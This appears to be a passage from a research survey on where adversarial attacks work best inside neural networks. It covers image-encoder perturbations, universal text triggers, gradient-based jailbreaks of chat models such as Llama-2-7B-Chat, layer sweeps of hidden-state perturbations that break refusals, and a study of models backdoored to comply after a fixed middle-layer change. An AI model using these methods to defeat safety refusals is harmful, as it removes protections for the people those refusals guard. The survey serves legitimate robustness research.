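Here $z$ is the hidden state entering the attention block, $z'$ is the one entering the MLP block, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. Multiplying out the brackets gives four paths. The path along both skip connections keeps its full strength, each path through one block is scaled by $\gamma$, and the path through both blocks is scaled by $\gamma^2$. If $\gamma$ were 0.9, the path through both blocks would keep 81% of its strength in each layer, and the reduction would compound across layers.

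Wang and colleagues completely removed some gradient paths near the end of two surrogate models to see which paths help an attack transfer, then tested the resulting images on VGG19. In ResNet-18, removing the gradients through the last two blocks raised the success rate from 52.5% to 62.1%. In a vision transformer, removing the gradients through both an attention block and an MLP block raised it by only 2.3 percentage points. Removing the attention gradient helped more than removing the MLP gradient. When they used separate values of $\gamma$ for attention and MLP blocks, transfer again depended strongly on the attention value. They speculate that attention picks up features specific to one model.

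The Skip Gradient Method treats all layers alike, so the attacker doesn't have to choose one. Methods that require a choice have given conflicting results on vision transformers. Kuvshinova and colleagues found that the first layer was the best target, but *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (2025) found that the last layer was best and the middle layers worst in DINOv2, a vision transformer whose hidden states serve as input to separate classifiers and other programs. The paper suggests that attacking the last layer works best because the classifier uses its output directly, but it doesn't explain why the middle layers were the worst targets.

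The two attacks' different constraints may explain some of the disagreement. Kuvshinova and colleagues' attack could change only a few pixels, whereas the DINOv2 attack limited the overall amount of noise. But both networks were vision transformers, so using a transformer does not by itself determine whether early, middle or late layers are the best target.

### Image encoders in vision-language models

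A vision-language model passes a picture through an image encoder, which is a vision transformer, and feeds the result to a language model alongside the text. The attacker can still make small changes to pixels, but their effect must pass through the language model before it reaches the answer. *Exploiting Vision Encoder Vulnerabilities for Universal Adversarial Perturbations on Large Vision-Language Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) investigated which parts of the encoder an attacker should target.

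An attention block computes a query, a key and a value vector for each patch. It compares one patch's query with the other patches' keys to get the attention weights, which determine how much of each of their values the patch takes. Kim and colleagues divided the encoder into early, middle and late layers. For each group, and for all layers together, they built separate universal perturbations for the queries, keys, values and attention weights. Each perturbation turned the targeted vectors as far as possible from their original directions.

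They then asked each model to name the main object in a picture and counted the attack as successful if the answer differed enough in meaning from the model's answer to the original picture. The table gives the success rates for attacks on the value vectors.

| Layers attacked | LLaVA-1.5 | InstructBLIP | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 65.5% | 62.7% | 90.3% |
| Middle | 93.6% | 93.7% | 96.0% |
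| Late | 36.2% | 66.4% | 91.6% |
| All | 21.8% | 40.5% | 88.9% |

Attacking the values in the middle layers worked best in all three models, and attacking the values in all layers worked worst. Kim and colleagues argue that some layers resist the attack, so including them dilutes its effect. This dilution may come from the attack's objective, which rewards the average movement of all the targeted vectors. Moving a value vector in a late layer therefore counts as much as moving one in a middle layer, even if it hardly affects the language model. Both attacks could make the same changes to the pixels, so the attack on all layers could in principle have found the same perturbation as the attack on the middle layers, but it did worse because its objective was a less accurate measure of damage.

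Kim and colleagues also write that the middle layers are the most vulnerable for all four components, but their figures for LLaVA-1.5 contradict this. Attacks on its queries succeeded 61% of the time in early layers and 36% in middle layers, and attacks on its keys succeeded 81% of the time in early layers and 48% in middle layers. In InstructBLIP, attacks on the middle-layer queries and keys worked almost as well as attacks on the values. The result for middle-layer values is therefore more reliable than the general claim about middle layers. Their explanation is that the middle layers combine information from across the picture and the values carry that information onward. This is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

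The choice of layer mattered much less in Qwen2.5-VL, the newest of the three models. The gap between attacking the middle layers and attacking all layers was 7 percentage points, compared with 72 in LLaVA-1.5. Some of the apparent successes on Qwen2.5-VL may reflect ordinary variation in its answers. In the main experiments, two of its answers to the same unaltered picture differed 20% of the time, compared with 9% for LLaVA-1.5, under the stricter of two criteria for counting answers as the same.

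Tests that score a model's accuracy on questions about pictures avoid this problem and show a similar pattern. On one standard set of questions, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy fell from 80% to 72% when the attack targeted the encoder's final output, and to 0.3% when it targeted the middle-layer values. Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy fell from 79% to 46% with the first target and 43% with the second, a small difference because the final output was already a good target in that model.

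To find the vulnerable layers, Kim and colleagues built an attack for each layer group and measured how far it turned the language model's last hidden state. This measure predicted success fairly well and doesn't require judging any answers. But it can be computed only after running the attack, so a layer sweep is still needed, though it is easier to score.

*SGHA-Attack* (2026) also targets several layers of an image encoder to help attacks transfer to other vision-language models, on the grounds that attacking only the final output makes too little use of earlier layers. Such transfer can be difficult. In *VEAttack* (2025), attacks built on the encoders of Qwen-VL and mPLUG-Owl2 hardly worked on other models.

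### Finding words with the Jacobian

The closest equivalent of a universal perturbation in text is a trigger. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) defines a trigger as a short sequence of tokens that pushes a model towards a particular prediction when added to any input from a dataset. In one test, a model correctly recognised 90% of the pairs in which one sentence followed from another, but fewer than 1% once a trigger was added. Wallace and colleagues found their triggers by following the gradient of the output error.

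Tsymboi, Malaev and colleagues (2023), in *Layerwise universal adversarial attack on NLP models*, targeted a hidden layer instead. They applied Khrulkov and Oseledets's Jacobian criterion to text classifiers based on BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, three fairly small transformers. They searched for the trigger that, according to the Jacobian, would move the target layer's hidden state furthest.

For images, the criterion gives a direction in which to change the pixels. The same calculation on text gives a direction in embedding space, and there may be no word in that direction. The attacker could instead test each word in the vocabulary at each position in the trigger, but that would take tens of thousands of passes through the model for each batch of text.

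Tsymboi and colleagues avoid this by temporarily allowing each position to contain a mixture of words. A position might be 60% one word and 40% another, and its embedding is then the weighted average of theirs. If the table $V$ contains the embeddings and $W$ the proportions, the trigger is $WV$. The attacker looks for

$$\max_{W}\ \sum_{x} \big\lVert J_\ell(x)\,(WV - t)\big\rVert_q^q$$

where $t$ is the current trigger, $J_\ell(x)$ is the Jacobian of layer $\ell$ for input $x$ with that trigger in front, and the proportions at each position must be non-negative and add up to 1. As before, $q$ determines how much weight the largest movements receive.

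An attacker can't type a mixture of words, but the best score can always be reached without one. The function is convex, so its value at a mixture is never higher than the weighted average of its values at the words in the mixture. At least one of those words must therefore score as high as the mixture. For example, suppose three words would move a one-number hidden state by −3, 2 and 2, and the score is the square of the movement. An equal mixture moves it by only 1/3 and scores 1/9, but the first word alone scores 9.

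Finding the best pure word still takes a lot of computation, so Tsymboi and colleagues approximate the function by its slope at the equal mixture and shortlist the words with the highest estimated scores. In the example, the slope at 1/3 is positive, so the two words that move the hidden state by 2 get the highest estimates. Each scores 4, but the better word moves the hidden state in the opposite direction. Because of such errors, the attack tries every word on its shortlist and keeps the one with the highest fooling rate.

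The method therefore uses the hidden layer only to find candidate words, and chooses between them using the model's final output. This may be one reason the method was no better than an ordinary trigger search when the attacker had full access to the victim model. Averaged over 15 combinations of model and dataset, triggers of up to three tokens had a fooling rate of 38.9% with the layerwise method and 38.4% with the ordinary one. For triggers of up to six tokens, the rates were 43.2% and 43.1%.

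Achieving this took about 325 GPU-hours, compared with 5. Steps of the layerwise search were no slower on average than those of the ordinary one. Almost all the extra time came from trying 12 layers with six values of $q$, or 72 combinations for every model, dataset and trigger length. Once attackers have chosen a layer, they can use the Jacobian to propose words, but Tsymboi and colleagues did not use it to choose the layer.

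In direct attacks on language models, the higher layers were generally the best targets, whereas Khrulkov and Oseledets had found that layers near the input worked better in image classifiers. Tsymboi and colleagues think the triggers exploit accidental links in the training data between particular words and answers. Fine-tuning a model to classify text mostly changes its higher layers, so these links would probably be stored there.

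To support this, they measured how much more often each trigger word appeared with one answer than chance would predict, and found that many ranked near the top of the vocabulary by this measure. But Wallace and colleagues had found the same for triggers that did not target a hidden layer. So the test is good evidence that triggers exploit links between words and answers, but not that those links are in the higher layers.

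When triggers built on one model were used against another, the layerwise method had an average fooling rate 9.3 percentage points higher than the ordinary method. It did better in 14 of 18 cases. The largest gain was for triggers built on ALBERT and used against RoBERTa on a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, where the rate rose from 34% to 69%.

This comparison gives the layerwise method an advantage. Tsymboi and colleagues took the best trigger from each of the 12 layers, tested all 12 on the victim with separate validation data, and used the best one in the final test. For the ordinary method, they had only one trigger, chosen on the surrogate. Picking the best of 12 can raise the fooling rate even if no layer is better to attack than the others. They acknowledge that this tuning was crucial and that a fairer comparison might need a different validation procedure. For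 instance, they could also have chosen from 12 different triggers for the ordinary method.

They found a smaller gain of 7.1 points when moving triggers from one task to another on the same model, again after choosing among the layers. They suggest that lower or middle layers may be better targets for these transfers, because different tasks share more of what the model learned before fine-tuning in those layers. In both kinds of test, some changed answers may not be mistakes, since adding a negative word to a film review, for example, can make the review more negative.

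### Why ILA failed when applied directly

*Improved Generation of Adversarial Examples Against Safety-aligned LLMs*, by the group that had developed perturbation decay for images, tested ILA on Llama-2-7B-Chat, a 2023 chat model trained to refuse harmful requests. Li and colleagues added ILA to an existing attack called greedy coordinate gradient, which tries to make the model produce a chosen phrase by adding tokens to a request and repeatedly replacing them. At each step, the attack uses the gradient to shortlist replacements, runs the model on the shortlist and keeps the best. On 100 requests, adding ILA lowered the exact-match rate, the share of requests for which the model produced the chosen phrase, from 54% to 44%.

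ILA uses the movement of the hidden state in an earlier attack as a guide. It replaces the error's gradient at the target layer with this guide and backpropagates from there. ILA can therefore improve the search only if movement along the guide predicts the error better than movement along the gradient does.

Li and colleagues tested this by running an attack, recording the guide and the gradient at each layer, and then randomly changing the added tokens many times. For each new text, they measured the error and the hidden state's projection onto the guide and onto the gradient. The error's correlation with the projection onto the guide was at most 0.5 at every layer, while its correlation with the projection onto the gradient was above 0.8 after layer 14, so ILA had replaced the gradient with a worse predictor of the error.

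The guide may predict poorly because it records how far each part of the hidden state moved, but not how much that movement affected the error. Suppose a hidden state has one number for each of two tokens, and only the second number affects the error. If the earlier attack moved them by 10 and 1, the guide is $(10, 1)$. A replacement that moves only the first number by 1 scores 10 but has no effect, while one that moves only the second number by 2 helps but scores 2. The gradient would rank the second replacement higher.

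It was also harder for ILA's guide to improve on the gradient here than in transfer between image classifiers, where the gradient comes from a surrogate. Li and colleagues had the gradient of the victim itself, which was inaccurate only because replacing a token is a large change. Their result therefore doesn't show that ILA would fail to improve transfer between language models. With 100 requests, a drop of 10 percentage points could also be partly due to chance, but the correlations give an independent reason to expect ILA to do worse.

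### One token instead of the whole layer

Li and colleagues repeated the comparison for individual tokens at a middle layer. Neither direction predicted the error well at the tokens the attacker added. The gradient was the better predictor at the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the first word of its reply, but the guide was better at some later tokens.

They therefore used the guide at only one of these later tokens and kept the ordinary gradient everywhere else. They scaled the guide to the length of the gradient it replaced, so that this token would not get too much or too little weight. They also dropped the separate first attack and updated the guide during the search. This version reached an exact-match rate of 70%. It succeeded in 59% of attempts, compared with 38% for the original attack, when an automatic judge rated whether the replies were actually harmful.

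The main experiments simply used the middle layer. In tests at other layers, the one-token version beat the original attack at each one. Choosing the right token therefore mattered more than choosing the right layer. In an image classifier, by contrast, Huang and colleagues lost nearly all of ILA's benefit when they moved the target one layer too late.

### Gradients along the residual stream

The Skip Gradient Method worked on Llama-2-7B-Chat without such restrictions. Li and colleagues reduced the gradients through all the attention and MLP blocks, and the exact-match rate rose from 54% to 72%. Reducing the gradients through the skip connections instead lowered it to 0%. The improvement held over a wide range of values for how much to shrink the gradients. They also tested three other models:

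| Model | Original attack | Skip gradient | One-token ILA | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 54% | 72% | 70% | 87% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 37% | 52% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 73% | 93% | 83% | 94% |
| Phi-3-mini | 60% | 75% | 65% | 81% |

The two methods improved the exact-match rate in all four models. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the gain from using both was almost the sum of the separate gains, which suggests that the methods correct different errors. But producing the chosen phrase doesn't guarantee a harmful reply. The judge counted only 68% of the combined method's attempts on this model as successful.

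To find out why the Skip Gradient Method helps, Li and colleagues compared the part of the gradient that flows through each skip connection with the part that flows through the block beside it. In most blocks, the two parts pointed in partly opposite directions. For example, if the skip connection contributes $(3, 1)$ and the block contributes $(-2, 0)$, the total is only $(1, 1)$. Shrinking the block's contribution moves the total closer to the skip connection's direction. This improves the search if that direction better predicts the effect of changing a token.

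They tested this by activation patching. They changed one token, recorded the resulting values at each block's output and each skip connection, and inserted these values one at a time into a run on the unchanged text. Replacing a skip connection's value changed the error much more than replacing a block's output. They conclude that adversarial information travels mainly along the skip connections, which together carry the residual stream.

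This fits the way a transformer works, but the comparison was unequal. At block 40, the skip connection carries the token's embedding and everything the previous 39 blocks have added, so replacing it changes all of that at once, while replacing the block's output changes only one addition. Replacing the skip connection would probably have the larger effect even if every block contributed equally to the attack. The result shows that a disturbance persists in the residual stream, as Elhage and colleagues' account would predict, but the blocks may still have created or amplified much of it.

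Wang and colleagues used the Skip Gradient Method on language models for its original purpose, to make attacks transfer. They built attacks on Vicuna-7B and tested them on four other models from 2023. The success rate rose by 2 to 38 percentage points on every model, both for attacks tailored to one request and for attacks meant to work on many, though these results are averages of only two runs. The method therefore helped both with using one model's gradients to attack another and with using gradients to choose words.

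### Newer models

*Adversarial Lens* (Dhole, 2025) attacked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using replacement words drawn from the model's own hidden layers. Researchers can train a small add-on that turns the hidden state at any layer into a prediction of the next word. Dhole substituted such predictions from the middle of the model into written arguments, then had the same model judge the arguments' quality. Its accuracy fell from 42% to 34%. The accuracy of a version fine-tuned for the task fell from 60% to 57%.

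The test used only 75 examples, so the larger drop amounts to about six of them. In the published results for simple word replacement, average accuracy was lowest for layers 16 and 12, at about 39%, and highest for layer 28, at about 42%. Dhole writes that words from layers 16 to 28 generally did more harm than words from earlier layers, but the difference between the highest and lowest averages is less than three examples. Some replacements raised accuracy, so the experiment gives little reason to prefer any layer.

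In *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models*, Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues (2026) tested attacks on two models from 2025, Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-VL, and on LLaVA-1.5. They changed the images rather than the text, so the attacker could still make small adjustments. Their method also uses singular vectors, but in almost the opposite way to Khrulkov and Oseledets. It pushes hidden states towards the directions that the next weight matrix shrinks the most, so that information is lost.

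For example, a matrix that multiplies the first number of a hidden state by 5 and the second by 0.01 turns $(3, 4)$ into $(15, 0.04)$. If an attacker rotates the hidden state to $(0, 5)$, which has the same length, the matrix turns it into $(0, 0.05)$, leaving almost nothing for later layers to use. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues measure the average share of the hidden states' squared length that lies in the weakest directions. Here, the attack raises this share from 0.64 to 1.

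The full attack also tries to make the hidden states differ from those for the original picture, as many attacks on image classifiers do. On Qwen2.5-VL, tuning gave this part a weight of zero, so the attack worked best when it only pushed hidden states towards the weak directions. Pushing them towards the strongest directions did little harm. Compared with the best competing attack, the full attack reduced the similarity in meaning between descriptions of the original and attacked pictures by a further 8% to 20% on Qwen2.5-VL, but by at most a further 0.8% on Gemma 3.

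Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues attribute the difference to how many weight matrices nearly erase some direction. By one threshold, 12% of the matrices they examined in Gemma 3 did this, compared with 25% in Qwen2.5-VL and 28% in LLaVA-1.5. But the attack's advantage on LLaVA-1.5 was at most 7.5%. The share of such matrices may help explain why Gemma 3 was harder to attack, but it doesn't rank the three models correctly.

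The attack doesn't include a way to choose layers either. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues tried it separately on each layer of the image encoder, the language model and the part connecting them, using a small set of validation images, and kept the layers that worked best. They left choosing layers without such tests to future work.

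## Which layers of a language model are most vulnerable to direct perturbation?

Several layer sweeps have found that a language model's refusals are easiest to break by perturbing the hidden states in its middle layers. The most vulnerable range is usually broad, though, and its position changes with the kind of perturbation, the language of the request and the way researchers score the replies. Most of these experiments inject the perturbation directly into the hidden states, so their results apply to attackers who can run the model themselves.

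### A sweep through every layer of twelve models

The largest sweep is in *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, by Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025). They gave 100 harmful requests to each of 12 open-weight models, which had between 28 and 80 layers, and perturbed one layer at a time while the model wrote its reply. Across all 432 layers, this produced 43,200 replies, which another language model judged safe or unsafe. The main experiment used random vectors as perturbations. In a second version, run on four models, they used the gradient to find a direction that made a compliant reply more likely.

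Let $A_i^{(\ell)}$ be 1 if perturbing layer $\ell$ produces an unsafe reply to request $i$, and 0 if it doesn't. For $N$ requests, the success rates at a given layer, at the best single layer and at any layer are

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i A_i^{(\ell)}, \qquad \max_\ell \frac{1}{N}\sum_i A_i^{(\ell)}, \qquad \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \max_\ell A_i^{(\ell)}$$

Suppose there are ten requests and two layers. Perturbing one layer breaks requests 1 to 4, and perturbing the other breaks requests 4 to 6. The rates at the two layers are 40% and 30%, so the best-layer rate is 40%. The any-layer rate is 60%, because six of the ten requests break at one or both layers.

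The table gives the results for the four models that received both kinds of perturbation. Unlike the base versions, the Instruct versions were further trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

| Model | Random, best layer | Random, any layer | Gradient, best layer | Gradient, any layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B base | 55% | 96% | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 45% | 89% | 74% | 100% |
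| Llama-3.1-8B base | 69% | 99% | 64% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 41% | 96% | 82% | 99% |

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, random perturbations broke 96 of the 100 requests, but the best layer accounted for only 41 of these. The other 55 broke only at other layers. Gradient-guided perturbations broke 99 requests, 82 of them at the best layer. The vulnerability therefore looks more concentrated when the direction is well chosen than when it is random. A possible explanation is that a random vector only sometimes has a large enough component in a harmful direction, so luck partly decides which layers work for which request.

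Under random perturbations, the best layer's share of successful attacks ranges from 43% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 70% in the base version of the same model. Gu and colleagues write that the best layer contributes the majority of successes, which they infer from a correlation of 0.8 between best-layer and any-layer success rates across models. The correlation doesn't show this, because the two rates could rise together even if the best layer always contributed a minority.

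Chouldechova and colleagues found a problem with counting any success among many tries, and it applies to the any-layer rate because a 32-layer model gives the attacker 32 attempts at each request. If perturbing each layer broke a random tenth of the requests, independently of the other layers, about 97% would break at some layer ($1 - 0.9^{32}$), even though all layers were equally vulnerable. A 41% success rate at one layer would be very unlikely under those assumptions, so some layers really are more fragile than others. But the 96% any-layer rate is little help in identifying them. A useful comparison would be 32 different random perturbations at a single layer, which might also break nearly every request.

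The judge's errors add up across layers in the same way. In a test on one model, the judge agreed with human labels on 79% of replies. If it wrongly labeled 5% of failed attempts as unsafe, independently at each layer, the any-layer rate would reach about 81% even if no attempt succeeded. The rates also include requests that a model would have answered without perturbation. This matters little for the Instruct versions in the table, which rarely complied without it, but more for the four reasoning models in the sweep.

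The best-layer rate also depends on the random seed. When Gu and colleagues repeated the experiment with three seeds, the rate was 42%, 56% and 65% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, while the any-layer rate stayed between 92% and 98%. The 41% in the main experiment is therefore on the low side, and using the gradient probably helps less than the jump from 41% to 82% suggests. For the base version, the same three seeds gave 66%, 60% and 55%, so which version looks more fragile at its best layer depends on the seed.

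### Scaling the perturbation to the layer

Hidden states differ in size from layer to layer, so Gu and colleagues shift and scale each perturbation to match the mean and standard deviation of the entries in the hidden state it will disturb. Every layer then receives a change of the same relative size.

Perplexity, which is higher the less probable a model finds a text, shows how scaling the perturbation affected the models' replies. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's replies had an average perplexity of 886 with no perturbation, 702 with a scaled one and 623,489 with an unscaled one, so the perturbation wrecked the text unless it was scaled. For Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, the averages were 4.0, 7.8 and 6.5, so scaling made little difference. The models may have responded differently because their hidden states differ in size. Llama's average is also strangely high for unperturbed text, and a few extreme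 replies may dominate it.

Giving each perturbation the same mean and standard deviation as the hidden state makes the layers comparable, but it also makes the perturbation as long as the hidden state itself. If the average entry is near zero, a random vector of this kind is usually almost at right angles to the hidden state, so adding it turns the state by roughly 45 degrees and makes it about 41% longer. The paper's description of these changes as minor is therefore misleading.

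Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026), in *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, set a tighter limit. They perturbed one middle layer in each of three models with 2 to 3 billion weights, and allowed each entry of the hidden state to change by at most 0.5% of the largest entry. Optimised perturbations made the ordinary safety-trained models comply with 3% to 48% of harmful requests, while random perturbations within the same limit never produced more than 12% compliance. Random vectors probably succeeded so often in the larger sweep because they were large. Even the tighter limit may allow large changes, because some hidden states have a few enormous entries. If the largest entry is 200 times the typical one, a typical entry can change by as much as its own size.

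Jiang and colleagues summarise their results with a Latent Vulnerability Score, the loss of safety per unit of perturbation. They also trained versions of the three models to refuse as usual but comply when a small, fixed change is made at the middle layer. This raised the scores at that layer to 2.5 to 3.1 times their original values, and optimised perturbations succeeded on 54% to 86% of requests. Neither tests of ordinary behaviour nor a classifier applied to the hidden states showed a consistent difference from the original models. A layer's position in the network therefore does not determine its vulnerability, which can differ greatly between models that behave alike.

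### Where other studies find the peak

Li, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *CAVGAN*, injected learned perturbations into Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-8B, and found that layers near the middle worked best. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Safety Risks of Large Language Models through Concept Activation Vector*, pushed Llama-2-7B-Chat's hidden states for harmful requests towards those for harmless ones at layer 0, 10, 20 or 30. This reduced refusals at layers 10, 20 and 30 but not at layer 0. Four layers are too few to identify the most vulnerable one, but the results suggest that the very start of the network is a poor place to attack refusals.

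One explanation is that the first layers have not yet separated harmful requests from harmless ones. Xu and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each layer's hidden states, and in safety-trained models it did not reach 95% accuracy until layer 10 or 11. In *Targeting Alignment*, Noirot Ferrand, Beugin and colleagues (2025) measured the separation with a silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when each group is compact and far from the other. In five models, the score peaked at an intermediate layer and then fell. They suggest that later layers add information for other tasks, which dilutes the difference. This fits with vulnerability peaking in the middle layers, although they measured the separation without perturbing the models.

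A causal analysis from December 2025 points to earlier layers. In *SoK*, Zhao, Li and Sun (2025) removed runs of consecutive layers from Llama-2-7B and checked whether the model began to answer requests that it had refused. For each layer, they measured the share of requests that the model began to answer when they removed a run containing that layer. The share peaked at about 76% at layer 2 and was close to zero beyond layer 13. They conclude that the safety mechanism is concentrated in layers 2 to 12. This measure somewhat exaggerates the mechanism's breadth, because it also counts layers that have no effect themselves but were removed together with a layer that does.

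They then changed groups of seven layers in two other ways. In one test they switched off the units whose activity best predicted whether the model would refuse. In the other they shifted the hidden states towards those of harmless requests. The table gives the share of harmful requests that the model then answered.

| Layers changed in Llama-2-7B | Units switched off | Hidden states shifted |
|---|---|---|
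| 2 to 8 | 10.8% | 66.8% |
| 12 to 18 | 8.0% | 58.4% |
| 22 to 28 | 0.4% | 54.8% |
| All layers | 46.8% | 92.8% |

Removing late layers or switching off their units hardly matters, but shifting their hidden states works almost as well as shifting those of early layers. Both can be true because each layer adds its output to the residual stream. Removing layer $\ell$ deletes only its own addition, $F_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$, and leaves everything earlier layers have written. Suppose layer 5 marks a request as harmful by writing a 3 into one entry of the stream, and the model refuses if this entry is still above 1 at the end. Removing layer 25 leaves the 3 in place, so the model refuses. Subtracting 3 from the entry at layer 25 erases the mark, so the model complies. Shifting hidden states can therefore succeed at any layer where a signal is still present, even though removal only identifies the layers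 that create it.

Only one of the studies, *Depth Charge* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026), reports that deeper attention layers are more vulnerable. It perturbed the outputs of individual attention heads. Each head's output is a small contribution to the residual stream, so this result need not contradict sweeps that change the whole hidden state.

The pattern of vulnerability across layers can differ in other kinds of language model. Diffusion language models start from a reply made of blanks and fill it in over several passes, rather than writing from left to right. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) added a fixed direction to the hidden states of three such models, one layer and one token position at a time. In LLaDA-8B-Instruct and LLaDA-1.5, safety fell mainly at certain middle-to-late layers and a few positions. In MMaDA-8B-MixCoT, it fell across nearly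 all layers and positions, with no clear peak.

The ranking also depends on which kind of failure researchers measure. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) simulated random hardware faults rather than deliberate attacks. In Llama3.2-3B, faults in layer 0 caused errors nearly 30% of the time, and the rate dropped quickly in later layers. In the smaller Llama3.2-1B, the rate stayed below 10% at every layer. An early layer can therefore be critical for producing correct output, even if perturbing it does little to weaken refusals.

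### Late perturbations and garbled text

The advantage of the middle layers depends partly on whether the reply has to make sense. In the *CAVGAN* experiments, Li and colleagues found that perturbing early layers left the text readable but rarely stopped the model from refusing. Perturbing late layers often removed the refusal, but the replies became repetitive and full of meaningless characters. Perturbing the middle layers gave the best combination of compliance and readable text.

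Researchers commonly score such attacks by searching each reply for refusal phrases such as "I cannot" and counting the attack as successful if none appear. Xu and colleagues point out that a garbled reply passes this test. When they attacked Qwen-1.5-7B-Chat, the keyword test gave a 100% success rate on one set of requests, but GPT-4 judged only 66% of the replies useful. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the figures were 100% and 92%. The keyword test missed this large difference between the models, and it can also miss differences between layers.

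An invented example shows how the choice of score can change the best layer. Suppose researchers perturb three layers and sort 100 replies from each:

| Perturbed layer | Refusals | Readable harmful replies | Garbled replies | Success by keywords | Success if the text must be readable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 90 | 10 | 0 | 10% | 10% |
| Middle | 25 | 70 | 5 | 75% | 70% |
| Late | 5 | 40 | 55 | 95% | 40% |

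The late layer is the most vulnerable when attacks are scored by keywords, but the middle layer is the most vulnerable if the text must be readable. The right score depends on the goal. Garbled text counts as a success for someone who only wants to make the model useless, but not for someone studying whether the model will give harmful help.

Gu and colleagues told their judge to count nonsensical replies as safe, which should lower the scores of any layers where perturbation mostly garbles the text. But the judge made mistakes on about a fifth of the test replies, so garbled replies may still inflate those layers' scores somewhat.

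Perturbations to late layers probably spoil the text because few layers remain to reduce their effect. The model turns the last hidden state directly into probabilities for the next token, so a change near the end can raise the probability of tokens that have nothing to do with the request. Once the model writes such a token, it becomes part of the context for the tokens that follow.

An earlier perturbation leaves more layers that can undo its effect. Xu and colleagues observed such a recovery in Llama-2-7B-Chat. They changed the hidden state at layer 10 until their classifier labeled the request harmless, but the probability of harm estimated by the classifiers for the following layers gradually rose again. When they changed layers 10 to 13 together, it did not recover. They infer that a limited number of layers jointly determine whether the model treats a request as harmful.

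*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) offers a similar explanation for when a model recovers from an injected vector while writing. In Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers, injecting at layer 33 gave clearer examples of recovery than injecting at layer 50. The paper suggests that injecting earlier leaves more computation to correct the disturbance. The researchers chose layer 33 partly for these clearer examples, and acknowledge that this could introduce bias. Their explanation remains a hypothesis, but it is consistent with the recovery that the classifiers detected in Llama-2-7B-Chat.

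### How sharp is the peak?

If only one layer were fragile, attacks on the layers next to it would succeed much less often. ASABench, from Gu and colleagues, can be used to check this. It contains 4,862 attacks on eight models, and each attack had turned a safe reply into an unsafe one. For each model tested, Gu and colleagues report the success rate at the layer where attacks succeed most often and at the nearest layers before and after it. The table gives these rates for six models, counting layers from 0.

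| Model | Best layer | Before it | Best | After it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B base | 17 of 28 | 32% | 33% | 31% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 9 of 28 | 57% | 60% | 53% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B base | 27 of 28 | 40% | 44% | none |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 14 of 28 | 20% | 36% | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B base | 23 of 32 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17 of 32 | 35% | 35% | 35% |

In five of the six models, moving from the most vulnerable layer to a neighbouring one lowers the attack success rate by at most 7 percentage points. In both versions of Llama-3.1-8B it makes no difference, so calling layer 17 or layer 23 "the most vulnerable" is arbitrary. Only Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct shows a large drop, from 36% at layer 14 to 20% at the layer just before it. ASABench contains only attacks that had already worked once, so its rates are not comparable with those of the main sweep.

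In all three models, the best layer is 6 to 13 layers earlier in the Instruct version than in the base version. This is weak evidence for a general rule, because there are only three pairs and their peaks are so flat. But it fits the finding that training can make a particular layer fragile. It also resembles the result for CKA change points, which predicted the effects of fine-tuning in a chat model but not in its base version. The base version of Qwen-2.5-7B is also an exception to the rule about middle layers, since its best layer is the last one.

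In *Multilingual Safety Signals Are Multi-Layered*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) also present evidence that several layers are fragile. They strengthened and then weakened the attention and MLP blocks of one layer at a time and counted how many replies to harmful requests were safe in each case. A layer's sensitivity score was the difference between the two counts. In all four models they tested, the second- and third-highest scores were a substantial fraction of the highest.

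The ranking of layers by sensitivity changed with the language of the request. Layer 8 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was sensitive in many of the 18 languages tested, but Japanese and Korean had additional peaks at layers 12 to 14, and Dutch had additional peaks at layers 18, 19 and 29. A sweep in English alone would miss these additional peaks.

The sensitivity score can miss layers that matter. If strengthening and weakening a layer each reduced the number of safe replies from 900 to 600, the difference between the two results would be zero and the layer would look unimportant. Li and colleagues also used a tool that splits hidden states into separate, interpretable features. At layer 3, the features that responded to harmful requests mostly concerned particular words. At layer 11 they had more to do with deception and illicit intent, and at layer 15 with broader kinds of abuse. If different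 layers detect different signs of harm, disturbing one layer may leave the others working.

Zhao and colleagues' results from switching off selected units are consistent with this. When they switched off units in only the early, middle or late group of layers, Llama-2-7B answered 10.8%, 8.0% and 0.4% of harmful requests respectively, a total of 19.2%. When they did so in all layers at once, it answered 46.8%. The three groups leave out 11 of the 32 layers, which may explain part of the gap. The rest would mean that layers can compensate for one another, so ranking layers individually would understate the effect of disrupting several together.

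There are exceptions to the broad peak. *AnchorRep* (2026) describes a defence that changes hidden states at a chosen depth, and a sweep to find the best depth. In Mistral-7B, intervening at 43% to 47% of the network's depth made the model unusable, but intervening at 50%, only one or two layers later in a 32-layer network, did not. The paper attributes this to the earlier intervention disrupting safety features while the model is still forming them. Although this was a defence rather than an attack on the model's refusals, it shows that the usefulness of the text can collapse within a very small range of depth.

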